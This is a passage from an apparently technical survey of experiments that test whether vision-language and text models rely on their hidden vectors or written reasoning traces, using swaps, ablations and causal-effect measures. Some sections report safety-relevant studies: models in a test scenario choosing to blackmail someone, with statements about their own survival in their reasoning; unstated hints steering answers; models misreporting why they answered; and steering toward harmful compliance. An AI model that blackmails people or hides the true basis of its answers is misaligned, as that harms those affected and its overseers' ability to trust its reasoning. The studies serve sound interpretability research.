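One result does not fit this explanation. On BabyVision, a set of artificial puzzles, Monet (SFT) scored 36% with its own vectors and 29% to 31% with each of the four replacements, including another image's region. But always choosing the most common option would have scored 38.5%, so this is weak evidence that the vectors help. ILVR's results on GQA are not evidence either way, because it opened a hidden block for only 1.1% of the questions and so scored the same in every condition.

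### A control with the same data and computation

Even if the content of the vectors doesn't matter when the model answers, it might have mattered in training. To test this, Viveiros and colleagues trained two versions of LanteRn on the same examples, one with the correct vectors and one with meaningless pause tokens that took up the same number of steps. They first removed the roughly 30% of examples that a large model could answer without seeing the picture.

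Both versions scored 79% on new questions, even though the first received the correct vectors during the test as well as in training. The first version also scored 79% when noise replaced those vectors. In the earlier notation, V(1,1), V(1,0) and V(0,0) are all 79, so the reading effect and the training effect are both zero. A slot effect is still possible, because both versions had the extra steps.

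Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, make the missing comparison for similar models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Monet's training questions without hidden vectors, which raised its average over four benchmarks from 63.5% to 65.8%. Models fine-tuned on the same data with hidden vectors averaged 66.5% to 67.8%. Fine-tuning without the vectors therefore achieved more than half of their gain over the original model, and the vectors added 0.7 to 2.0 points.

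Even that remainder seems to depend little on what the vectors contain. Guo and colleagues replaced the contents with zeros, noise or a fixed vector, and average accuracy changed by at most 2.7 points. They then looked at the questions that a model answered correctly with its hidden block and incorrectly without it. In most versions of ILVR and of their own model, MVH, 78% to 100% of these answers stayed correct when only the block's opening and closing markers were left. The markers may prompt the model to attend more closely to the picture before it answers. In two versions, zeroing the markers lowered accuracy by 59 and 65 points. But it also made the models open one hidden block after another without finishing, so the drop reflects that breakdown more than lost information.

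### Ignoring the channel, or filling it badly

A region cut from a picture gives a model no information that it can't get from the whole picture. Viveiros and colleagues suspected that models learn to ignore their vectors for this reason, so they built two training sets in which the vectors provide new information.

For the simpler one, they covered the relevant region of each picture but still made the correct vectors from the uncovered region. They then trained LanteRn again and compared it with the versions trained on complete pictures:

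| Accuracy on VisCoT | Complete pictures | Relevant region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct vectors | 79% | 75% |
| Another image's region | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% |
| Trained with pause tokens | 79% | 59% |

With the region covered, the vectors raise LanteRn's score by 16 points, and the whole gain is a reading effect. LanteRn can therefore use its hidden channel when training encourages it. Even with the correct vectors, it scores four points lower than on complete pictures, probably because a few vectors cannot encode everything in the region.

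The other training set uses shapes like the pieces in Tetris. The model sees a shape before and after a rotation, and has to choose which of four pictures shows a third shape rotated in the same way. The intermediate image shows the result of the rotation without colour. With 4,000 training examples and 400 test questions, the accuracies were:

| Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.86 |
| The model's own | 0.33 |
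| From another example's intermediate image | 0.30 |
| Noise | 0.26 |
| Zeros | 0.25 |
| Trained with pause tokens | 0.34 |

Chance performance is 0.25. The trained model depends heavily on the content of its vectors, since replacing the correct vectors with those from another example lowers its score by 56 points. But when it has to produce the vectors itself, as it does in normal operation, it does no better than the version with pause tokens.

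The correct vectors may make this task very easy. In the sample that Viveiros and colleagues print, the question gives the angle of rotation, and the label of the intermediate image combines the name of the third shape with that angle. The image thus appears to show the answer, so the model would only have to find the matching option. If so, the 0.86 is good evidence that the model reads its vectors, but little evidence on whether they help it work out a rotation.

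A model can therefore fail to gain from its hidden vectors for two reasons, and giving it the correct vectors helps to tell them apart. If accuracy stays about the same, the model either doesn't use the vectors or doesn't need them. The published version of LanteRn (SFT), for example, scored 78% on VisCoT with its own vectors and 79% with the correct ones. If accuracy rises sharply, as in the Tetris task, the model can use correct vectors but produces poor ones. Better training data might fix the first problem, but the second requires a better way of producing the vectors.

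Measurements of the vectors suggest that the published models have both problems. For 300 questions, Viveiros and colleagues checked whether the vectors a model produced were closer to the correct vectors for that question than to those for the other questions. The right match was among the ten closest in at most 10% of cases, against 3.3% by chance. Errors also build up inside the block. LVR's seventh vector was closer to its target when the model was given the correct first six vectors (cosine similarity 0.478) than when it had produced the first six itself (0.430).

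### From picture to vector to answer

Li and colleagues treated the same kind of model as a causal chain in which the picture and question (X) produce the vectors (Z), which influence the answer (Y). They tested each link separately.

To test the link from X to Z, Li and colleagues gave LVR, Monet and a model called Mirage many different questions and compared the vectors the models produced. At the same position in the block, the vectors for different questions were very similar, and the similarity increased at later positions. Li and colleagues conclude that the vectors carry little information about the input.

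High similarity alone does not establish this. Suppose each vector is the sum of a large part common to all questions and a smaller individual part at right angles to the common part and to the other individual parts. If the individual part is 23% as long as the common one, the cosine similarity between two vectors is 1/(1 + 0.23²), or about 0.95, even though their individual parts have nothing in common. In the Tetris task, the correct vectors had an average similarity of 0.90, yet the model scored 0.86 with the correct vectors and 0.30 with those from another example.

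Li and colleagues also asked Monet 30 new questions about details that its vectors should have captured. It got 76.7% right with the picture, but with only the vectors it did worse than a model guessing from the question text. This is better evidence that the vectors contain little usable information, although Monet had not learned to answer from vectors alone.

To test the link from Z to Y, they replaced all of Monet's vectors with the same fixed vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V\* and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks. Mirage's score on a route-planning task changed by less than a point in almost every condition. The exception was a version that fell from 77.0% to 35.5% when all its vectors were close to zero, because it began to repeat itself. The same version scored 76.2% when its vectors were replaced with noise that matched their mean and spread.

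Li and colleagues call this causal mediation analysis, but testing the two links separately does not measure a mediated effect. Measuring one would require giving the vectors the values they would have for a different picture while the rest of the model still received the original, which is the idea behind Pearl's natural indirect effect. Both links can exist without any such effect. For example, the vectors might vary with the colours in the picture, and setting the vectors to zero might change the answer, yet the variation due to colour might never change it. If either link is completely missing, the picture cannot affect the answer through the vectors. But Li and colleagues found weak links, not missing ones, and they measured the second by accuracy instead of by how many answers changed.

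A more direct test keeps the picture and question but replaces the model's vectors with those it produced for another example. When Guo and colleagues did this, the model switched to the other example's answer in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases. They compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but should compare it with how often the same model ordinarily gives any particular wrong answer. A model that is right two-thirds of the time and spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options would give each wrong answer about 11% of the time. The swapped vectors therefore seem to have changed few answers to the other example's.

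### Describing the image in words

As an alternative, Li and colleagues trained a model called CapImagine to describe the intermediate image in words. They had another model rewrite Monet's training examples in this form and kept the 17,000 best. CapImagine scored 85.9% on V\*, against 79.6% for Monet trained on the same 17,000 examples.

The descriptions account for only part of this result. A version with a single placeholder in place of each description scored 82.7%, up from the original 76.4%, which is about two-thirds of the full gain.

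CapImagine's answers do depend on its text. When another model rewrote the descriptions so that they led to a wrong conclusion, the score on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. But the comparison with Monet is not entirely fair, because CapImagine received a false argument while Monet received only an uninformative fixed vector. A fairer comparison would give CapImagine the description of an unrelated image.

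### Continuous tokens in text models

Similar vectors exist in models that work only with text. In a method called Coconut, the model feeds its last internal state back in for a few steps instead of writing out its reasoning. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained four language models to reason with five such vectors or with written steps. They then swapped the vectors or the written steps between questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

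| Model | Accuracy, vectors swapped | Answers changed | Accuracy, written steps swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9% | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8% | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4% | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1% | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9% |

Swapping LLaMA 3 8B's vectors left its accuracy about the same but changed nearly 18% of its answers. Unless those changes are random variation between runs, the model responds to its vectors, although having the right ones doesn't make it more accurate. The studies of visual models that report only accuracy would have missed such an effect.

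Zhang and colleagues also nudged the internal states in a direction that makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests. In LLaMA 3 8B, the nudge succeeded 50% of the time when applied to the written steps and 5% when applied to the vectors. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were almost equal, at 11.9% and 9.6%. Written reasoning usually has many more than five tokens, so nudging the written steps also changed more internal states.

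The models had learned to use Coconut's vectors on logic puzzles, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so the vectors may have been of little use there. Viveiros and colleagues cite another study by Dilgren and Wiegreffe in which models could solve logic problems without most of their hidden vectors but seemed to rely on them more in mathematics.

### Models whose hidden tokens carry weight

Depth tokens are a clear example of information that a model uses. In *Ablate-to-Validate*, models had to produce a map of distances in a photograph and then identify which of several marked points was closest to the camera. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B represented the map as 100 codes from a fixed list, and another as four continuous vectors.

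| Depth map used in the test | Codes | Continuous vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 71.2% | 68.6% |
| Correct | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| Random | 51.3% | 67.2% |

The same model trained without a depth map scored 58.9%. Both versions benefit from having one, by 12.4 and 9.7 points, but only the version with codes depends on the map's content. It lost its entire gain, falling to 58.9%, when all its codes were the same. The continuous version kept most of its gain with random vectors. It was the best of 12 continuous versions, three of which did worse than the model without a map, so its benefit is probably overstated.

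Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, reply that continuous vectors can contain useful information that the trained model has learned to bypass. They gave the original, untrained model vectors that a model had produced at successive points in its training. Vectors from later points made the original model more accurate, whereas the accuracy of the model in training fluctuated. They attribute this to the combined loss, because a model can reduce the text part of it by using the picture directly. As a remedy, they keep the weights fixed and adjust the vectors separately for each question, first towards relevant parts of the picture and then to make the model's predictions steadily more confident. This raised accuracy on several benchmarks, but the evidence that the model uses the vectors would be stronger if vectors adjusted for another question failed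 to help.

Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, also blame the loss, and they changed it. The usual text loss is equally low whether a model gets the answer from its vectors or from the picture and its own written reasoning. Their method, AnchorSim, adds a term that rewards a difference between the predictions with and without the vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{JSD}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid C),\ \pi(\cdot\mid \tilde C)\big)\Big]$$

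C is everything the model has received and produced so far, C̃ is C without the vectors, and JSD measures the difference between two probability distributions. The reward alone could produce a model whose output depends on its vectors for no good reason, so AnchorSim also trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has access to the right answer.

Luo and colleagues then disturbed the first block of vectors and had each model regenerate the rest of its reasoning. Without AnchorSim, 15% to 17% of the answers changed and accuracy did not fall. With AnchorSim, 29% to 37% changed and accuracy fell by up to nine points, from 60%. The drop in accuracy is more informative than the increase in changed answers, which the new term is meant to produce. AnchorSim also raised the average over nine benchmarks from 59.7% to 62.4%.

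Park and colleagues went further with CVRR, a design that forces the model to rely on its hidden state. The hidden state starts from the model's representation of the question after it has seen the picture. The model updates this state over several steps, looking at the picture again each time, then loses access to the picture and has to answer from the final state. Replacing that state with one from another question lowered accuracy on V\* from 81.2% to 14.0%.

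In another test, Park and colleagues used pairs of similar pictures that share a question but have different answers, and swapped only the final states. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. The two figures add up to 100% because, after the swap, the part of the model that writes the answer receives exactly what it would have received for the other picture. The design guarantees this result, so it confirms that the picture affects the answer only through the final states, but it doesn't show that the hidden state is useful.

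The design does not guarantee that the model will still answer well. When Park and colleagues retrained six other models, including LVR and Monet, so that their answers also had to come through the vectors, none scored above 39.8% on V\*. A model without the picture scored 35.6%, so these vectors carried hardly any of the information needed. CVRR avoided this drop in accuracy, but its hidden steps gave it little advantage over ordinary training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on the same data with normal access to the picture, scored 80.6% on V\*, answering just one fewer question correctly than CVRR.

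## Written reasoning steps

Language models solve many problems more accurately if they write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps, called a *chain of thought* or *reasoning trace*, may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. Models can reach right answers after wrong steps, keep their answers when researchers edit the steps, and sometimes gain as much from training on irrelevant steps as on correct ones.

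Unlike a dodge score or a teammate's message, a trace brings in no outside facts, because the model writes it using only the problem and its own weights. It can store intermediate results for later use, and each extra word gives the network another round of computation. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes two early studies of these possibilities. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues truncated, corrupted and paraphrased traces to see whether the answers depended on them. In 2024 Pfau and colleagues found that meaningless filler tokens can improve performance on algorithmic tasks, although models need detailed training to benefit from them.

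### Traces from the wrong maze

For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A\* explores the cell n with the lowest value of

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the number left to the goal. A trace lists every cell that the algorithm reaches or finishes with, so a program can check each line.

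One model trained on correct traces followed by correct paths. Another trained on the same mazes and paths, but each trace came from a different maze. A third trained on the paths alone. Each had 500,000 training examples, and the table shows the percentage of valid paths on 1,000 new mazes of each kind.

| Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
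| Loop-free, made by another method | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Loop-free, with long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Cave-like, with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

If we treat swapped traces as the uninformative substitute, the 69.9-point gain on familiar mazes is a slot effect of 73.3 points minus a 3.4-point loss from having correct traces. For models trained on a different kind of maze, with randomly placed walls, swapped traces led to much higher accuracy than correct ones (89.1% against 56.2%).

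These comparisons test whether the benefit requires traces about the right maze, but not whether a trained model uses the trace it writes. The model trained on correct traces may follow its own closely, and 97.7% of its valid paths on familiar mazes came with a fully valid trace. Testing this would require replacing its trace with one from another maze and letting it write the path, which would supply the missing V(1,0).

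Swapped traces may help because they give the network thousands of extra steps of computation. Valmeekam and colleagues also suggest that consistency matters. When they varied the share of swapped traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%.

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions, did not make the traces more meaningful. Afterward, the model trained on swapped traces solved 99.5% of familiar mazes, and the model trained on correct traces solved 89.6%. The swapped-trace model still never wrote a valid trace. For the model trained on correct traces and mazes with randomly placed walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

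### Word problems where swapped traces don't help

Irrelevant traces had a different effect in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), by Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues. They used iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems whose solutions a program can check. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and the number of manatees in each salt marsh is three more than that, so 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so a manatee's 21 + 18 = 39 organs become 16, and the marsh's 21 × 16 = 336 become 14.

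Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. Some models trained on traces in which the first part was a jumble of its own words and numbers. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
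| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Unlike in the maze result, training on swapped traces gave no benefit. The swapped model scored 82%, while a model with no traces scored 88%, a slot effect of −5.9 points. Correct traces raised accuracy by 18.3 points over swapped ones, and by 66.8 points on problems with 20 operations. The swapped model's average is high because the test includes many short problems. It solved nearly all problems of up to four operations but only about 20% of those with fifteen, and always answering zero would score about 15%.

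The two studies may disagree because A\* traces are much longer. An iGSM trace has about one sentence for each quantity, which leaves less room for extra computation. The tasks also differ in other ways, including the form of the answer, so length is only one possible explanation. Neither result supports a general rule about whether the content of traces matters in training.

The shuffled traces show that content can be useful to a model even when it is useless to a reader. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, no trace passed the checker, yet the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces. The shuffled sentences still contained the names and intermediate values, and the rest of the trace was intact.

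### Right answers after invalid steps

Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer after an invalid trace. Invalid traces preceded 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations had no errors in form or arithmetic. They used the wrong quantity or named one that didn't exist, which a reader could detect only by comparing them with the problem.

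The model may still have used an invalid trace to reach its answer. In the manatee problem, the number of salivary glands and the number of manatees per marsh are both 21. A trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands fails the check, but the next step still uses the right value. So the 31.6% measures how often a correct answer comes without a valid derivation, not how often the model ignores its trace.

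A trace without unnecessary steps is not good evidence of planning either, because a model can learn from its training data how much to write. Of the traces that the model trained on the shortest correct traces wrote for 15-operation problems, 99.9% had no unnecessary steps. When Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that computed every quantity, the share fell to 40.2%.

### Wrong examples before reinforcement learning

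Developers often train a model to imitate written solutions before they start reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested whether those solutions have to be right. They used OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They introduced errors into the steps, the final answers or both, in 10% to 100% of the examples.

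After imitation alone, average accuracy was 43.6% with correct examples and 13.8% when every example contained an error. When reinforcement learning followed imitation, accuracy was about 60% in both cases. Reinforcement learning without imitation reached only 35.0%. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

Training on eight tiny examples worked even better. Each was a sum of two numbers with a random wrong answer, written in the format of a reasoning trace. A model trained to imitate these reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.9% for one trained to imitate eight correct sums. With other numbers of examples, correct and wrong sums gave similar results, so the gap at eight is probably chance variation between runs.

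The early examples therefore didn't have to be correct to help. They seem to have taught the model the expected layout for its steps, which made reinforcement learning more effective. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to the original problems, so the model could learn better steps later. Its final traces may be meaningful, and it may rely on them.

### Planting a sentence in the trace

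Researchers have to intervene on a finished model's trace to test whether the model uses it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's trace stating that it should avoid that item, for a reason that was either absurd (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups misuse Einstein's name). The model then continued the trace and answered.

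Each of three models answered every request 100 times under each condition, for 45,000 answers in all. The table gives the percentage of answers that included the expected item.

| Model | No insertion | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

These models clearly use the content of their traces here. However, the inserted sentence is an instruction, and the questions have no single right answer that could contradict it. A false step in a calculation might have much less effect, because the model can check it against the problem.

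Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. With the absurd reason, DeepSeek-R1 gave the inserted sentence as its reason in 5.1% of replies, Qwen3-235B in 17.9% and Qwen3-8B in 1.0%. With the plausible reason, the figures were 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. The other replies gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to cover more fields. The researchers appear to have asked the question even when the item was still in the list, which would make these percentages too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen rates would change little, because those models had dropped the item in most answers. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of what it used.

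### How a model can repair an edited trace

Edits to calculations produce very different results. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine models on 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved. They cut each model's own reasoning trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven edits. These included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters and a paraphrase of the trace up to that point. The model then continued each edited trace eight times.

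Most models still gave the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly every problem. Results on science and logic problems were similar. The smallest model recovered least often, and early edits did more damage than late ones.

In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a number that is 12 less than nine times N, so 500 + N = 9N − 12 and N = 64. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model rejected the rule in its next sentence and went back to the conditions in the problem. It could do so because the problem and the earlier correct steps were still in the text. Once it had written the equation again, the false rule had no further effect on the answer.

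If a model gives the same answer after a false step is added to its trace, that is weak evidence that it ignores the trace, because it may have corrected the error. Suppose a false step would change 90% of answers if left uncorrected, but the model corrects 95% of such steps. Then only 4.5% of answers would change, although the model reads the step every time and usually depends on it. Researchers can measure the step's own effect by making the model answer immediately after the edit. If the model continues reasoning first, the test measures the effect that remains after any corrections.

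These models use their reasoning traces, since editing a trace changed what they wrote next even when their answers stayed the same. Inserting Wikipedia text made the rest of the trace 53% to 665% longer on average, depending on the model. In ordinary traces, about 15% of sentences express doubt, often with the word "Wait". This share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

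Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed expressions of doubt from the existing text, and the models then expressed doubt in fewer of their own sentences (7.6%). It also lowered accuracy more consistently than the other edits, even though it preserved the meaning, so the wording of a trace can matter separately from its mathematical content. Adding "Wait" after an edit often helped. When the edit had introduced an unrelated topic early in the trace, adding "Wait" raised the share of logic problems with mostly correct answers by 20.5 percentage points.

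Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's edited trace. QwQ-32B gave mostly correct answers on 97.1% of problems when it continued the smallest model's traces and on 99.3% when it continued its own. The smallest model did so on 67.1% with QwQ-32B's traces and 65.3% with its own. Recovery therefore depended much more on which model continued the trace than on which had started it. But every model had already solved these problems, so a better trace had little room to help. The earlier steps might matter more on harder problems.

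### Replacing steps with ones the model might have written

Another weakness of editing by hand is that the inserted text may look so out of place that the model ignores it or quickly writes over it. To avoid this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, had the model generate many possible next sentences and picked one with the desired meaning.

In a scenario where models often decide to blackmail someone, inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into their reasoning barely changed how often they did so. Sentences with the same kinds of meaning that the model had generated at that point had a much larger effect, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. Of the handwritten sentences, 24.5% had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. An experiment that uses only handwritten edits can therefore underestimate how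 much a model relies on its written reasoning.

Removing a sentence raises the problem of repair again, because the model may write the same idea later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, and called the number of attempts its *resilience*. They then measured the sentence's effect by comparing the distribution of decisions A with and without it:

$$\text{effect}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A\mid \text{idea of } S_i \text{ absent throughout})\ \big\|\ p(A\mid S_i)\,\big]$$

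The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the two distributions are the same. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their effect was a D_KL of only 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely options, a D_KL of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

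The result for survival statements is more convincing than the result for plans. A model that has decided against blackmail for some other reason will also stop writing plans for it. By selecting traces in which the plan never returned, the researchers may have picked ones that were already leading to a different decision. That other reason may therefore account for part of the larger effect for plans.

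### Hints that influence a trace without appearing in it

Information can also influence a trace that never mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the trace did not mention the hint in at least 80% of cases for the three smaller models. Many researchers call such traces *unfaithful*, meaning that they do not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

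To see whether these traces still influenced the answer, Zaman and Srivastava mixed prompts and traces. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint. Let c and c_h be the traces that the model writes for each, and let p_h be the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects then become

$$\text{NDE}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{NIE}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big]$$

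Measuring the direct effect means adding the hint to the question but keeping the original trace. Measuring the indirect effect means keeping the original question but supplying the trace written when the hint was present.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was often about as large as the direct effect, so a substantial part of the hint's influence passed through traces that didn't name it. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was a line of metadata giving the answer, while the indirect effect was usually larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the answers. Some larger models were exceptions. For Qwen3-32B with the metadata hint, the indirect effect was negative, so the traces written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

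The classification of traces is less certain than these effects. The automatic judge recognised only 31% of the mentions that human annotators found, so some traces classified as not mentioning the hint may mention it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words and got similar results.

A more basic difficulty is that a trace can state its conclusion. If c_h ends with "so the answer is B", that sentence will make B more likely even if the earlier steps had no effect. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by transferring traces a sentence at a time. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's hint made the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the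 first sentence of the trace, then the first two sentences, and so on, and had it finish the trace 100 times from each point.

The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, and no single sentence was decisive. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had received a hint. This suggests that the hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. However, the researchers had chosen traces that ended in the hinted answer, and any such trace would make that answer more likely as it went on. A useful control would be traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If the answer became more common in the same way in those traces, the gradual rise would reflect how traces lead to answers in general rather than how hints work.

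### The case for hidden states and the case for content

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should look for reasoning mainly in a model's hidden states and treat the written trace as a partial view of them. The strongest evidence is that probes can often predict whether an answer will be right before the model has written the relevant steps, and that adjusting a few internal features can improve a model's reasoning without prompting it to write any steps. Both findings are hard to explain if the reasoning happens only in the text, and extra computation alone cannot explain why particular internal features matter.

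Wang also compared changes to the text, changes to hidden states, and extra computation, using equal compute for each. On GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected set of school mathematics problems, changing hidden states did best. Keeping the important hidden states while corrupting the text gave accuracy 4.9 points higher than keeping the text while disabling those states. On HotpotQA, where the set-up made the answer depend on a written search plan, keeping the text was better by 1.9 points. Extra computation did best on harder mathematics. The best method led by only 1.9 to 3.4 points across the three problem sets. Wang presents the view as a default assumption that can fail on particular tasks.

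The evidence that a model relies on its hidden states rather than its written reasoning is weaker than it first appears. A model can use its earlier words only by turning them into hidden states, so disabling those states may also stop it from reading what it wrote. The resulting loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that the text was unimportant.

Wang and Reid make the best case that content matters more than length. They sampled many traces from 25 models and paired short and long traces in which the same model followed the same plan for the same question. The longer trace in each pair had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. For 13 reasoning models trained independently of one another, the longer traces were 0.5 points less accurate on a set of mathematics problems, with an interval from −1.0 to 0.0. Length helped the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models by 1.9 points, and it also helped some models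 without special reasoning training on easier problems.

When longer traces did better, the extra text contained more checking, such as putting a result back into the equation. Elaboration alone made no difference. In a separate experiment with six models, Wang and Reid padded short traces with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Accuracy with the padded traces stayed within about five points of accuracy with the short traces alone. Real reasoning of similar length gave accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than the padded traces did.

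These results are strong evidence against the idea that any extra tokens will help an ordinary model. They don't show that extra computation can never be enough, because these models weren't trained to use filler. The maze models were trained on irrelevant traces and gained over 70 points from them. Checking involves both content and computation, so its association with success doesn't show which of the two matters.

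### An experiment that would separate them

Wang proposes comparing six conditions:

| Condition | What changes |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Text | The meaning of a written step that matters for the answer |
| Control for text | The same amount of text, without that change in meaning |
| Hidden state | An internal state thought to carry an intermediate result |
| Control for hidden state | A comparable disturbance that should not affect that result |
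| Computation | More processing, with no targeted change to text or hidden states |

The manatee problem would suit this design because every step has a known consequence. Suppose the researcher changes the written number of organs per manatee from 16 to 5 and has the model write the final step immediately, so that it can't correct the edit. A model that relies on the written number will multiply 21 by 5 and answer 13. A model that has already worked out the result internally will still answer 14. For the reverse test, the researcher would leave the written 16 in place and replace the hidden states at other positions with those from a matching problem in which the number is 5. An answer of 13 would then mean that the model relied on its hidden states over the text.

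To test whether extra computation alone could explain the benefit, the researcher would train another model with the steps replaced by an equal number of pause tokens. If it performed as well as the model trained on correct traces, extra computation would be a sufficient explanation, though the model trained on correct traces might still use their content. Reliance on the trace could also vary with difficulty. A model that can solve a four-operation problem without written steps may keep its answer of 14 whatever the trace contains, but base its answer on an altered number when the problem has fifteen operations.

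## Correlated inputs and backup routes: when removal tests mislead

If a reasoning model keeps its answer after an edit to its trace, it may have ignored the edit or corrected it. Removal tests are similarly ambiguous when a model can get the same information by more than one route. Blocking one route may change the output little, even if the model normally depends on that route. Careless removal can instead overstate the model's reliance on the information, because the altered input may do more damage than the missing information would.

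### Two thermometers

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side, and we want to predict the temperature y in a nearby shed from their readings, x₁ and x₂. In standardised units, each reading has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.999. The shed's temperature is x₁ plus random noise with variance 0.1. Model A uses x₁ alone as its prediction of y, and Model B uses x₂ alone. The loss is the average squared error.

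| Model and input | Loss |
|---|---|
| Model A, real readings | 0.100 |
| Model A, x₁ shuffled between days | 2.100 |
| Model A, x₁ redrawn to fit x₂ | 0.104 |
| New model trained without x₁ | 0.102 |
| Model B, real readings | 0.102 |
| Model B, x₁ shuffled between days | 0.102 |

Retraining without x₁ barely increases the loss because x₂ contains nearly all the information x₁ does about the shed. This redundancy is a property of the data and doesn't show which inputs a particular model uses. Shuffling x₁ multiplies model A's loss by 21, so model A depends on its first thermometer and will fail if that thermometer breaks. Model B is almost as accurate and never responds to x₁, so a good model doesn't have to use it.

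Redrawing x₁ to fit x₂ hides model A's dependence on it, just as redrawing the maze sensor's reading to fit the camera would.

When a model relies on both inputs, testing them one at a time also understates that reliance. Model C predicts the average of the two readings. Shuffling either reading alone raises its loss by 0.5, but replacing both with the readings from another day raises it by 2.0. This kind of redundancy may be why the direct bias in Tank Trouble changed so few choices. It also made the messages in the matrix games unnecessary.

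### Reliance across all good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the *model reliance* of a model f on an input X₁ as a ratio of two losses:

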